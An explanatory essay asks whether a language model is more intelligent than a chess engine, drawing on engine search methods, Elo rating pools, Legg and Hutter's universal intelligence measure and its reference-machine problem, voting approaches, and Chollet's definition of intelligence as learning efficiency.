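# Is a language model as intelligent as a chess engine? Comparing the intelligence of narrow and general algorithms

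## The two kinds of system and what the question asks

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves, usually by searching ahead through possible moves and replies and scoring the resulting positions. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and to reason. Stockfish, the best-known engine, plays only chess and beats every human player. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini write software, translate, prove theorems and answer medical questions, but they lose to Stockfish at chess. People call both kinds of system intelligent, but the word may not mean the same thing in both cases, and it may not be possible to use it to rank one system above the other.

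Chess was a standard test of machine intelligence for decades because strong play seemed to demand planning and rational judgement. Claude Shannon sketched a chess-playing machine as early as 1950. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using fast search and a handwritten scoring formula. This weakened the case for chess as a test of intelligence so much that *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) could describe the game as "largely reduced to brute force search".

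### How a chess engine chooses a move

To choose a move for White, a chess engine lists White's legal moves, then Black's replies to each, then White's answers to those, down to some depth. It scores every position at that depth, usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). It then works back up, assuming that Black always picks the move that is worst for White and White the move that is best, and plays the move with the highest resulting score. This method is called minimax search. Its plain form is impractical because even with only 20 legal moves in each position, four moves by each side make about 26 billion lines.

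Alpha-beta pruning removes most of that work without changing the answer. Suppose the engine has found that move A leaves White half a pawn ahead against the best defence. It then considers move B, and the first reply it examines wins a white knight. Black may have an even better reply, but B is already worse than A, so the engine skips the remaining replies. Pruning saves the most work when the engine examines good moves first, so engines use a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one.

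Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) at the AI company DeepMind described these parts of Stockfish 8 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. That version also made riskier cuts based on chess knowledge, and it played out pending captures before scoring a position. Otherwise, it might have stopped just after its queen took a pawn and scored the position as a pawn up, even though the queen was about to be captured. The score was a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and the developers tuned the weights partly by hand.

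Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 and removed the handwritten scoring formula entirely in 2023. When the Stockfish team announced version 19 in September 2026, it reported that it had trained the current network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a network from a rival engine, Leela Chess Zero.

Leela is based on Silver and colleagues' AlphaZero, which uses neither handwritten chess knowledge nor alpha-beta search. A single large network takes in the position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search then makes many passes down the tree. Each pass favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have led to good estimates so far and that earlier passes have seldom tried. At the end of each pass, the network estimates the result from the new position, and the search includes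 this estimate in the running average for every move on the path. When time is up, the engine plays the move that the search has tried most often.

AlphaZero starts from random weights and the rules of the game. It plays itself, and training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result (−1, 0 or 1), v is the result the network predicted, p is its move probabilities, and π is the share of visits that the search gave each move. The squared error term trains the network to predict the result. The logarithm term trains it to produce, without looking ahead, move probabilities close to those the search produced by looking ahead, so the next search starts from better probabilities. The last term, scaled by the constant c, keeps the weights small.

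After nine hours and 44 million games of self-play, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The two ran on different hardware (four of Google's specialised chips against 64 processor threads), so the match didn't compare their methods alone. But it did show that a program can beat one that searches almost a thousand times as many positions if it guesses better where to look. Silver and colleagues also ran the same algorithm on Go and on shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and it beat a leading program in each. However, they trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. "AlphaZero" therefore refers both to a fairly general learning procedure and to three narrow players, and whether it is general or narrow depends on which is meant.

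Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Its neural network produces move probabilities, which steer the search towards some moves, and result estimates, which score the positions the search reaches (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). Recent Leela networks are transformers, the same broad design as language models. The one examined in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a token of text. It has 109 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, who contribute to the Leela project, found that their transformer added more than 100 rating points over an older network of similar size. Leela with such networks finished ahead of Stockfish in one cup and two other events of the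 Top Chess Engine Championship, but Stockfish has won every main season since late 2020.

The two engines still make different mistakes. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish and built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish put itself seven pawns ahead. Its score stayed above three pawns, which normally means a near-certain win, for over 100 moves, but the game was drawn. Given the same position, Monroe and Chalmers's largest network put the chance of a draw at 76% and picked the only move that held. They chose this position to show their network at its best, so it is weak evidence of average strength. It does show that "brute force" is a poor description of what separates engines from language models in 2026. Both kinds of system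 now use trained neural networks, and Leela's is even in the same family as those of language models. The plainer differences are in their inputs, their outputs and how much of the world their training covered.

### How a language model produces a move

A language model has no built-in board or list of legal moves. Software splits text into tokens (words, fragments of words and punctuation marks), and the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of being next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. To get a chess move, someone has to write the position as text, either by listing the moves so far or by using Forsyth–Edwards Notation, a one-line code in which "4K3" stands for a row that is empty except for a white king on the fifth square. The model continues the text, and the harness (the software, prompt, tools and rules through which a tester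 runs the model) extracts a move from the continuation.

A chess engine selects from a list of legal moves that its code generates from the rules. A language model can write any string, including an illegal move, which the harness then has to reject, ask again or declare the game lost. Chess positions are also awkward to represent as text. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, adapted a small language model to chess and found that its tokenizer, the component that splits text into units, treated the names of squares inconsistently. They also worried that "bishop" and "knight" would carry over their meanings from outside chess. They therefore added new tokens for the 64 squares and the 12 kinds of piece.

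The first stage of training, next-token prediction, rewards a model for predicting the move that somebody wrote down, good or bad. Predicting a club player's next move is a different skill from finding the best one. Consistent with this training, OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5 predicted the human's move in 53.7% of positions from online games, according to figures that Monroe and colleagues compile. Maia-2, a network built for that task, managed 52.0%, and their own Maia-3 reaches 57.1%.

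Later training changes what the model is trained to do. Developers show it examples of instructions carried out well, then let it attempt tasks, grade the attempts and adjust the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, this has produced models that write long passages of working before they answer. These reasoning tokens matter for chess because the model can draw on everything already written when it produces each new token. It can write down a candidate move, the opponent's reply and the resulting position, and then reject the move. This is a kind of search in prose, but it covers only a handful of positions where an engine would cover millions.

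A harness can also give the model tools. The model writes code or a request to another program, the harness runs it, and the output is added to the text. A model with this access could run Stockfish and play the moves Stockfish chose, so its results would reflect Stockfish's ability at chess. A statement about how well a language model plays is therefore incomplete without a description of what the harness allowed.

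### Elo ratings and rating pools

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, numbers whose differences predict results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a player rated 2200 against one rated 2000, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76. The stronger player should therefore score about 76 points from 100 games, which could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses a printed table instead of the formula. In the regulations that FIDE (2023) approved, the table also gives 0.76 for any gap from 198 to 206 points. An older FIDE handbook page, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to its tables.

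The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, which is why FIDE's regulations can call the scale arbitrary. A rating has meaning within a pool, a set of players connected by their results. Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, a guide for users of that large free chess site, warns against comparing ratings directly across sites. It adds that a common formula would not help, because the players would still be different people.

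The same engine can have very different ratings on different lists. CCRL's volunteer testers rated Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another on the same day (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics*). Both lists cover chess variants with shuffled starting positions, but they use different variants and different mixes of opponents. Two weeks earlier, the chess journalist Frederic Friedel had repeated his prediction that no engine would ever pass 4000 (*Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, ChessBase, 2026). Sixteen engines were above 4000 on the first of those CCRL lists. Friedel presumably had ordinary chess in mind, so this does not refute him, but his prediction has no definite content unless he specifies the pool of players being rated.

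Humans and top engines are rated in separate pools because no finite rating gap fits a result in which one side wins every game. FIDE's table lists a nominal 800 points for a perfect score, with a note that the true figure is indeterminate. The engine-testing site Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026) now calls its ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, instead of Elo. Language models add yet another scale. Bhaskar and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at the equivalent of a 2071 Lichess rating for fast games. From the gap between that and Stockfish's 3829, the formula predicts that the language model would score one point in about 25,000 games. Stockfish would clearly win, but the figure of 25,000 is worthless because the two ratings come from pools whose players have never played each other.

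### Four questions in one

The question "Is a language model as intelligent as a chess engine?" may be about chess. If so, the engine wins, and the only open question is how large its advantage is under a given harness.

The question may instead be about how many tasks each system can do. The language model can do so many more that the method of counting hardly affects the order. The engine cannot even explain its own move, and Bhaskar and colleagues call engines "silent experts". The method matters more when the systems are closer in number of tasks, because the count depends on how someone has divided activities into tasks beforehand. For example, Stockfish also plays Fischer random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start on shuffled squares. This could count as a second task, as 960 tasks (one for each starting position), or as no additional task.

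Some people who ask the question care less about present skill than about what it takes to acquire a new one. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. AlphaZero complicates this contrast, since the same procedure learned three games with almost no adjustment. Its chess training was efficient in time, taking only nine hours, but not in games played. It used 44 million games, and a person who played 20 a day for 60 years would need about a hundred such lifetimes to play that many. A finished engine's network does not change while it plays, and neither do a language model's weights in ordinary use, though the model can use new rules and examples in its prompt. The comparison might therefore be between two finished systems or between the training procedures that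 made them, and the answers may differ.

Under the remaining and most ambitious reading, systems are compared by a single score that covers chess, translation and every other task, so that any two can be ranked. Such a score needs a weight for each task, and the weights largely determine the ranking. Stockfish comes first if nearly all the weight is on chess, but the language model does if the weight is spread widely. Legg and Hutter proposed a general rule for setting the weights, under which Deep Blue gets a very low score despite its strength at chess.

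## Theory: can performance on all tasks be added into one number?

Legg and Hutter derived their rule for setting the weights by turning a verbal definition of intelligence into a formula. They compared many existing definitions and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this family of definitions among the closest that researchers have to a consensus. The formula gives a single number to anything that responds to its surroundings, so in principle it could rank Stockfish against a language model.

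### From a definition to a formula

In the formal setting, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent is a function π that takes everything exchanged so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment is a function μ that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. In a chess environment, which includes the opponent, the observation could be the board after the opponent's move, the action a move, and the reward 1 for winning and 0 for losing. An engine's search and a language model's token predictions both count as functions from histories to action probabilities, because the definition of an agent doesn't depend on how it works inside.

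Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out from the rewards, as a rat does in a laboratory. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices this from the results and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that, because the agent learns the task only from rewards, a low score may mean either that it is bad at the task or that it never found out what the task was.

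The next step is to add up the rewards over time, but which agent scores higher can depend on how many turns we count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn. Another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns it trails by 900 to 936. A common solution is to shrink later rewards at a fixed rate, but then the choice of rate can decide which agent is better. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The balance between early and late rewards is then built into each environment. The agent's expected total reward in environment μ, written V(π, μ), lies between 0 and 1.

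Legg and Hutter take "a wide range of environments" to mean all computable environments, those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so if they all had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, justifying this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, which rewards people for using Occam's razor. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents for using it too.

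To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program has to run on some particular universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A trillion random coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so every extra bit of program halves it. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is then the sum over all computable environments:

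Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ cannot exceed 1. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more initial probability, updates the probabilities as it observes more, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. Calculating Υ would require finding the shortest description of every environment, which no program can do. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating random programs, using them as environments and weighting the agent's results by program length.

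### How Deep Blue scores

The formula gives Deep Blue a very low score. Its expected reward in chess is very high, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little in any other environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learning agent that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten, the agent picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments. Legg and Hutter call this result reasonable, since they set out to measure general intelligence. Readers who find it absurd probably mean something else by "intelligence".

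To illustrate the sum with invented numbers, suppose that only three environments exist: a simple game with K = 3, a quiz with K = 5 and chess with K = 6. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64. A chess engine scores 0 in the game and the quiz and 1 in chess, so its total is 1/64, or 0.016. A language model scores 0.9 in the game, 0.9 in the quiz and 0.3 in chess. Its total is 0.9/8 + 0.9/32 + 0.3/64, or 0.145, about nine times the engine's.

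More than three-quarters of the language model's total comes from the simple game. Improving from 0.9 to 1 in that game would add 0.0125 to its total, which is more than the 0.011 it would gain by going from mediocre to perfect at chess.

This happens because the formula weights environments by how long they take to describe, not by how hard they are. Chess has short rules but is very hard to play well. An environment that rewards good translations probably takes much longer to describe than chess against a simple opponent, because its program has to contain enough of two languages to distinguish good translations from bad ones. If so, translation counts for even less than chess, and so do medical advice and most other things people use language models for. A language model would still probably score higher than Stockfish on Υ, because it can pick up simple patterns from the text it is given,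 while Stockfish can respond only to chess positions. But its lead would come mostly from tiny puzzles, some of which the basic table-keeping learner can also do.

Legg and Hutter no longer apply their measure so directly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes its use of the score as "not literal" and uses it to reason about what happens as the range of tasks widens. The report also points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a network design together with a training procedure, scored over its whole lifetime, rather than a finished language model. This would also change the comparison with chess engines, since AlphaZero's training procedure could score higher than any of the single-game players it produced. However, AlphaZero starts with the rules of each game, while an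 agent in Legg and Hutter's setting has to discover them.

### Changing the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, just as a program's length depends on the programming language. But any universal computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so changing machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most the interpreter's length. Legg and Hutter therefore describe K as nearly independent of the machine.

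For a weighted sum this is less reassuring, because bits added to K become factors in the weights. A difference of seven bits changes a weight by a factor of 128, and a difference of 100 bits changes it by more than 10^30. In the invented example, suppose that a second machine has chess built in, so that a single bit calls it up, while the simple game takes 10 bits and the quiz 12. The two systems play exactly as before:

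| | Simple game | Quiz | Chess | Engine's total | Language model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine's reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Language model's reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | | |
| K on the first machine | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.016 | 0.145 |
| K on the second machine | 10 | 12 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.151 |

The engine is now well ahead. Chess has one-eleventh of the total weight on the first machine and over 99% on the second. With these rewards, the engine moves ahead when chess has more than 56% of the weight.

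Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how far such changes can go. One of their constructions uses an environment in which one particular first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and every other first action leads to 0 forever. They scale rewards so that the total still cannot exceed 1. A reference machine can be chosen that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, an agent that begins with the right action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. Even AIXI can score below 0.001 if its own hypotheses are based on a different machine.

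Another construction can favour any agent that a computer can run. It uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent acts as the favoured agent would, but never gives reward again after the first deviation. Giving this environment enough weight brings the favoured agent's score as close as we like to the highest possible. Leike and Hutter note that this works even for an agent that does nothing. It also works for Stockfish and for any language model, so each has reference machines on which it is nearly the most intelligent agent possible.

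Leike and Hutter rightly call these machines unnatural, because favouring an agent this way requires building the agent's behaviour into the machine. We could reasonably rule such machines out if we had a good definition of a natural one. One proposal is to allow only machines that need a short interpreter on some standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter also describe Markus Müller's attempt to find natural machines by asking how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist.

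Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious in 2026, writing that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

Some reference machines are still more sensible than others, despite the 2015 result. A machine that describes chess in one bit would be an odd choice, and in any ordinary programming language many environments have shorter descriptions than chess. Stockfish would therefore probably rank low on most machines anyone would propose. But this conclusion depends on judging which machines are sensible, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary. The size of the gap is even less certain, because a difference of a few bits in description length can make it many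 times larger or smaller.

Some critics object to the weights whichever machine is used to set them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify them. The argument does have a gap, because Occam's razor is advice on what to believe when several hypotheses fit the data, and it doesn't imply that success in a simple environment matters more than success in a complicated one. That would follow if agents were more likely to meet simple environments, but a chess engine's users know which environment it will meet. According to *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025), any set of weights already assumes that success in one environment can be traded against success in another. A better choice of weights will not persuade someone who doubts this assumption.

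### Ranking without weights

Weights are unnecessary when one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on at least one, because it then comes out ahead under any positive weights. Today's Stockfish is ahead of Deep Blue in this sense, because it plays better chess and neither program does anything else. This kind of ranking is called a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked. The engine and the language model in the invented example are one such pair, since the engine is better at chess and the language model is better at the game and the quiz.

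This cautious answer is right for many purposes, but it means a single task is enough to prevent a verdict. A language model that improved at everything except chess would never rank above Stockfish in intelligence, even if it made discoveries in every science.

Leike and Hutter proved that the method cannot rank any agent below another when it covers all computable environments. If two agents behave differently, some computable environment leads both to the first point where their actions diverge, then rewards the supposedly worse agent's action forever and punishes the other's. The supposedly worse agent does better there, so the other is not at least as good in every environment. Even an agent that acts at random does not rank below AIXI. A partial order is therefore useful only for a limited list of tasks, and leaving a task off the list is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero.

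### Letting the environments vote

Another approach, from Alexander (2019) in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, treats environments as voters. Each one votes for whichever of two agents earned more reward in it, or for a tie if they earned the same. In the invented example, the language model beats the engine by two votes to one. This method doesn't use a reference machine. Alexander and Pedersen (2021) note in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* that a lead of 1 point earns the same vote as a lead of 1,000.

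Simple vote-counting has two problems. First, it is hard to decide how to divide activities into tasks, and the division can change the winner. If each of the 960 starting positions of Fischer random chess had a vote, instead of chess having one, the engine would win by 960 to 2. Second, the results can be circular. Suppose that three agents compete in three tasks, and that the order from best to worst is A, B, C in the first, C, A, B in the second and B, C, A in the third. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so "more intelligent than" would not rank the three agents.

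The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of trouble is hard to avoid. His theorem concerns rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, and it places two seemingly mild requirements on them. If every voter prefers one option to another, the group ranking must too. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how the voters order those two. With a finite number of voters, the only rules that meet both requirements are dictatorships, in which the group ranking always copies one particular voter's preferences.

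If environments vote on which agent is more intelligent, a dictator is a single environment that decides the result. Alexander shows why this is a poor way to compare intelligence, at least when the agents and environments are deterministic. For any agent and any one environment, another agent can earn exactly the same reward by ignoring everything it observes and replaying the first agent's actions from a list. If the environment were one game of chess against a completely predictable opponent, an agent that replayed a list of Stockfish's moves in that game would be judged as intelligent as Stockfish.

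Arrow's theorem assumes finitely many voters, but there are infinitely many environments. Alexander and Pedersen explain how this helps. Call a set of environments a majority if its votes alone are enough to win. If one majority ranks A above B and another ranks B above C, only the environments in both sets are certain to rank A above C. To rule out circular rankings, the overlap of two majorities must therefore also be a majority. With three environments, this produces a dictator. If the game and the quiz form a majority, and so do the quiz and chess, the overlap is the quiz alone, which then decides every election. With any finite number of environments, the overlaps likewise shrink to a single environment. With infinitely many, they need not, and mathematicians call a suitable collection of majorities an ultrafilter. Some ultrafilters have no dictator, so a consistent and non-dictatorial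 ranking of agents exists.

Nobody can use it, because the proofs that such ultrafilters exist do not construct one, and Alexander notes that it is impossible to exhibit a concrete example. Also, without a dictator, no finite set of environments is a majority, so no finite set of results can change the outcome. The ranking would be unaffected by a chess match, or even by all the tests ever given to language models.

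Chess could still matter if it came in infinitely many versions, for instance with one meaningless message before the game, or two, or three. An engine that ignored the messages would win all of these votes, but a language model could win infinitely many quizzes. Some ultrafilters without a dictator make the chess versions a majority, and others make the quizzes one. Voting therefore cannot settle the comparison between an engine and a language model until we choose an ultrafilter, which is the same problem as choosing a reference machine. This does not count against Alexander's project, which was to prove general theorems about comparisons of intelligence, such as whether more intelligent members make a more intelligent team.

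### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly, if we average performance over all possible problems and weight each equally, every method does equally well. This seems to make it pointless to look for one number that sums up performance on all tasks.

Suppose, for example, that an agent sees three binary digits and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four digits. Repeating the last digit is right for exactly 8 of them, and so is predicting its opposite, because each three-digit opening is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another. A language model, a chess engine adapted to output digits and a coin flip would also be right for 8 of the 16 on average.

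Legg and Hutter had already addressed the objection that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. They correctly reply that it assumes equal weights for all problems, which their measure does not. With equal weights, nearly all the problems are patternless, and an agent cannot use what it has seen to predict what comes next. Once regular environments count for more, an agent that detects regularities does better than one that does not. Legg and Hutter add that some other theorem of this kind might limit all computable agents, but they knew of none.

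In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) take the theorem to show that no general-purpose method is best for every problem. They conclude that definitions of intelligence covering everything computable are not feasible. In support, they argue that a system with finite energy must divide it among its tasks, so the share for each approaches zero as the number of tasks approaches infinity. A specialist should therefore outperform a generalist at the specialist's own task.

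The conclusion about specialists fits chess well, where Stockfish beats every language model. But the resource argument is separate from the theorem, and its weakness is that it treats each task as needing its own share of the energy. Many tasks overlap, so training on one can improve another. What a language model learns about English, for example, helps it with summaries, legal questions and quizzes. We can't work out how much real tasks overlap from a theorem about the average of all possible problems.

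A scale can also be useful even if no system can reach the top. Goldfeder and colleagues fairly object that nobody can build a system that does well at everything computable, but they are looking for a goal for AI research, not a scale. Legg and Hutter's scale doesn't require any agent to be best at every problem. Genewein and colleagues explain that even AIXI, which has the highest weighted average across environments, is not the best agent in every individual environment.

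### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

The same theorem came up in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, argued publicly with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves. He gave chess as one example, saying that humans are terrible at it because they lack the speed and memory to explore a large tree of moves. Elsewhere in his remarks, quoted by Fast Company (2025), he conceded that people are general across the problems they can imagine, but said that there are many they cannot imagine.

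Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people invented chess at all, and that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering can play it as well as the former world champion Magnus Carlsen does.

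Two months later, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, published a direct response to Hassabis. They write that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also extend the chess argument to Carlsen, who they say is good at chess by human standards but not by an objective standard, because programs far stronger than he is are not especially hard to write.

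Both sides are partly right, but both overstate their case. An ordinary laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, and it can run Stockfish or a spreadsheet. So being able to compute anything in principle does not distinguish a general intelligence from a computer with no programs on it. Hassabis also needs evidence that brains and AI models actually learn a wide range of things with the time and data they have, and the comparison to Turing machines does not provide it.

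On the other side, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, but most possible problems have no pattern, so nothing can learn them. Failing at these is no more a limitation of human intelligence than failing to predict a fair coin. "General" is also a comparative word in ordinary use. Fast Company mentions the objection that people may fall short at some tasks and still be generalists compared with a calculator. A language model is likewise a generalist compared with a chess engine, whichever of the two men is right about humans.

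Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give the most developed philosophical case against a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they draw the opposite conclusion. There are a great many goals and environments, and no privileged way to divide them into types or to weight the types. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they argue, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

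They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in patterns unlike the "familiar" ones of humans. If an AI system's abilities don't group together as they do in humans, one surprising failure is weak evidence about its other abilities. A language model that loses a piece in a simple chess position has shown that it is poor at that kind of position, but not that it is poor at reasoning in general, as the same mistake might suggest in a person who claimed to be an expert. By the same argument, Stockfish's brilliance at chess is no evidence of any wider ability.

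The argument about Model X and Model Y works well against precise numbers and against rankings of systems with different but similarly broad abilities, where a modest change in the weights reverses the order. It is less effective when comparing a language model with a chess engine. In the invented example, a model would have to give chess more than 56% of the weight to put the engine first, and even more if the language model were better at chess. It is hard to see such a model as an equally plausible measure of *general* intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess machines are narrower than humans on almost any plausible metric, and they should be able to say the same of chess machines and language models. Their argument does rule out the claim that the language model is, say, nine times as intelligent.

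### Letting a purpose set the weights

If there are no natural weights for the tasks, people can choose the weights themselves. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the set to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks a higher probability without excluding the rest. Under a strict limit, many of the mathematical guarantees for AIXI would no longer hold, and the measure would not meet Legg and Hutter's original aim of not depending on any species or culture. But the weights would reflect something people care about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly treat general intelligence as always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

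A stated purpose often makes it clear which system ranks higher. A grandmaster who wants to check an opening gives all the weight to finding the best move, so the engine ranks higher. An office that needs letters, code and summaries gives chess no weight, so the language model does. A chess teacher may care about both good moves and clear explanations, and the ranking may depend on how much weight the teacher gives each. The makers of practical capability indices also choose tasks and weights, whether or not they describe the choice as one of purpose.

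One objection is that this measures usefulness, not intelligence. A calculator is more useful than a mathematician to someone who needs a long column of figures added, but nobody concludes that it is more intelligent. The objection is sound for narrow purposes but weaker for broad ones, such as handling whatever problems a person or an organisation is likely to meet, because performance across such a range is much of what people mean by general intelligence. For a broad purpose, the chess result hardly matters, and the language model ranks above the chess engine under almost any reasonable weights.

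Even if everyone agreed on how to weight the tasks, the total would not show how a system came by its performance. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent by their definition if it succeeded in enough environments. They also leave computing efficiency out of the definition, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their measure rewards agents that learn quickly during the test, but it doesn't account for what an agent knew or how much training it had before the test. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks a measure should account for both, and he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

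## Theory: measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that we can infer intelligence from a person's skill at chess but not from a machine's. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that would help with many other things too. A machine's developers can give it the skill without those abilities, either by writing their own knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. Chollet illustrates the second method with a program that stores situations with a good response to each, and answers a new one by looking up the most similar stored situation. With unlimited examples it could do well at any video game, but it would fail at anything very different from its examples.

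Chollet distinguishes the process of intelligence from its products. Deep Blue's engineers used their intelligence to solve a new problem, and the program records their solution. He compares such a program to the ink and paper of a written proof. In his view, people confuse the process with its product when they complain that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine succeeds at something, such as chess.

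### The definition, term by term

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks nobody prepared them for, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

In the formal version, intelligence is a property of the learner, which Chollet calls the "intelligent system", and skill is a property of the "skill programs" it produces. During training, a task presents situations, such as chess positions. The learner produces a skill program, the program responds to the situations, and the learner uses the feedback to produce a better program. During evaluation, the last skill program responds to new situations without the learner, and its average result is its skill.

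The *scope* is the set of tasks on which we compare learners. For each task, we choose a value ω and a level of skill θ that counts as solving it. Chollet would set the values by human interests, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of a single absolute scale.

The remaining terms use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that solves a given task. Suppose the shortest program for one task is 1,000 bits long.

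*Priors*, P, are the share of this solution that the learner contains before training. If the solution is 1,000 bits long and someone who could copy from the learner's initial code would still need 800 bits to write it, P is 0.2. Irrelevant knowledge barely raises P, so a learner that knows French is hardly penalized for it when it learns chess.

*Experience*, E, is the relevant new information that training supplies, again as a share of the 1,000 bits. Repeated information counts only if the learner failed to absorb it before. If a fast learner masters a task in ten lessons and a slow one needs a hundred, Chollet counts ten lessons for the first and all hundred for the second.

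*Generalization difficulty*, GD, measures how much the evaluation differs from the training. We take the shortest program that would have been perfect in training and count the extra bits needed to turn it into the solution, with the learner's initial code again available to copy from. If 400 extra bits are needed, GD is 0.4. If the program needs no changes, GD is 0 and the task adds nothing to the learner's score, because it required no adaptation.

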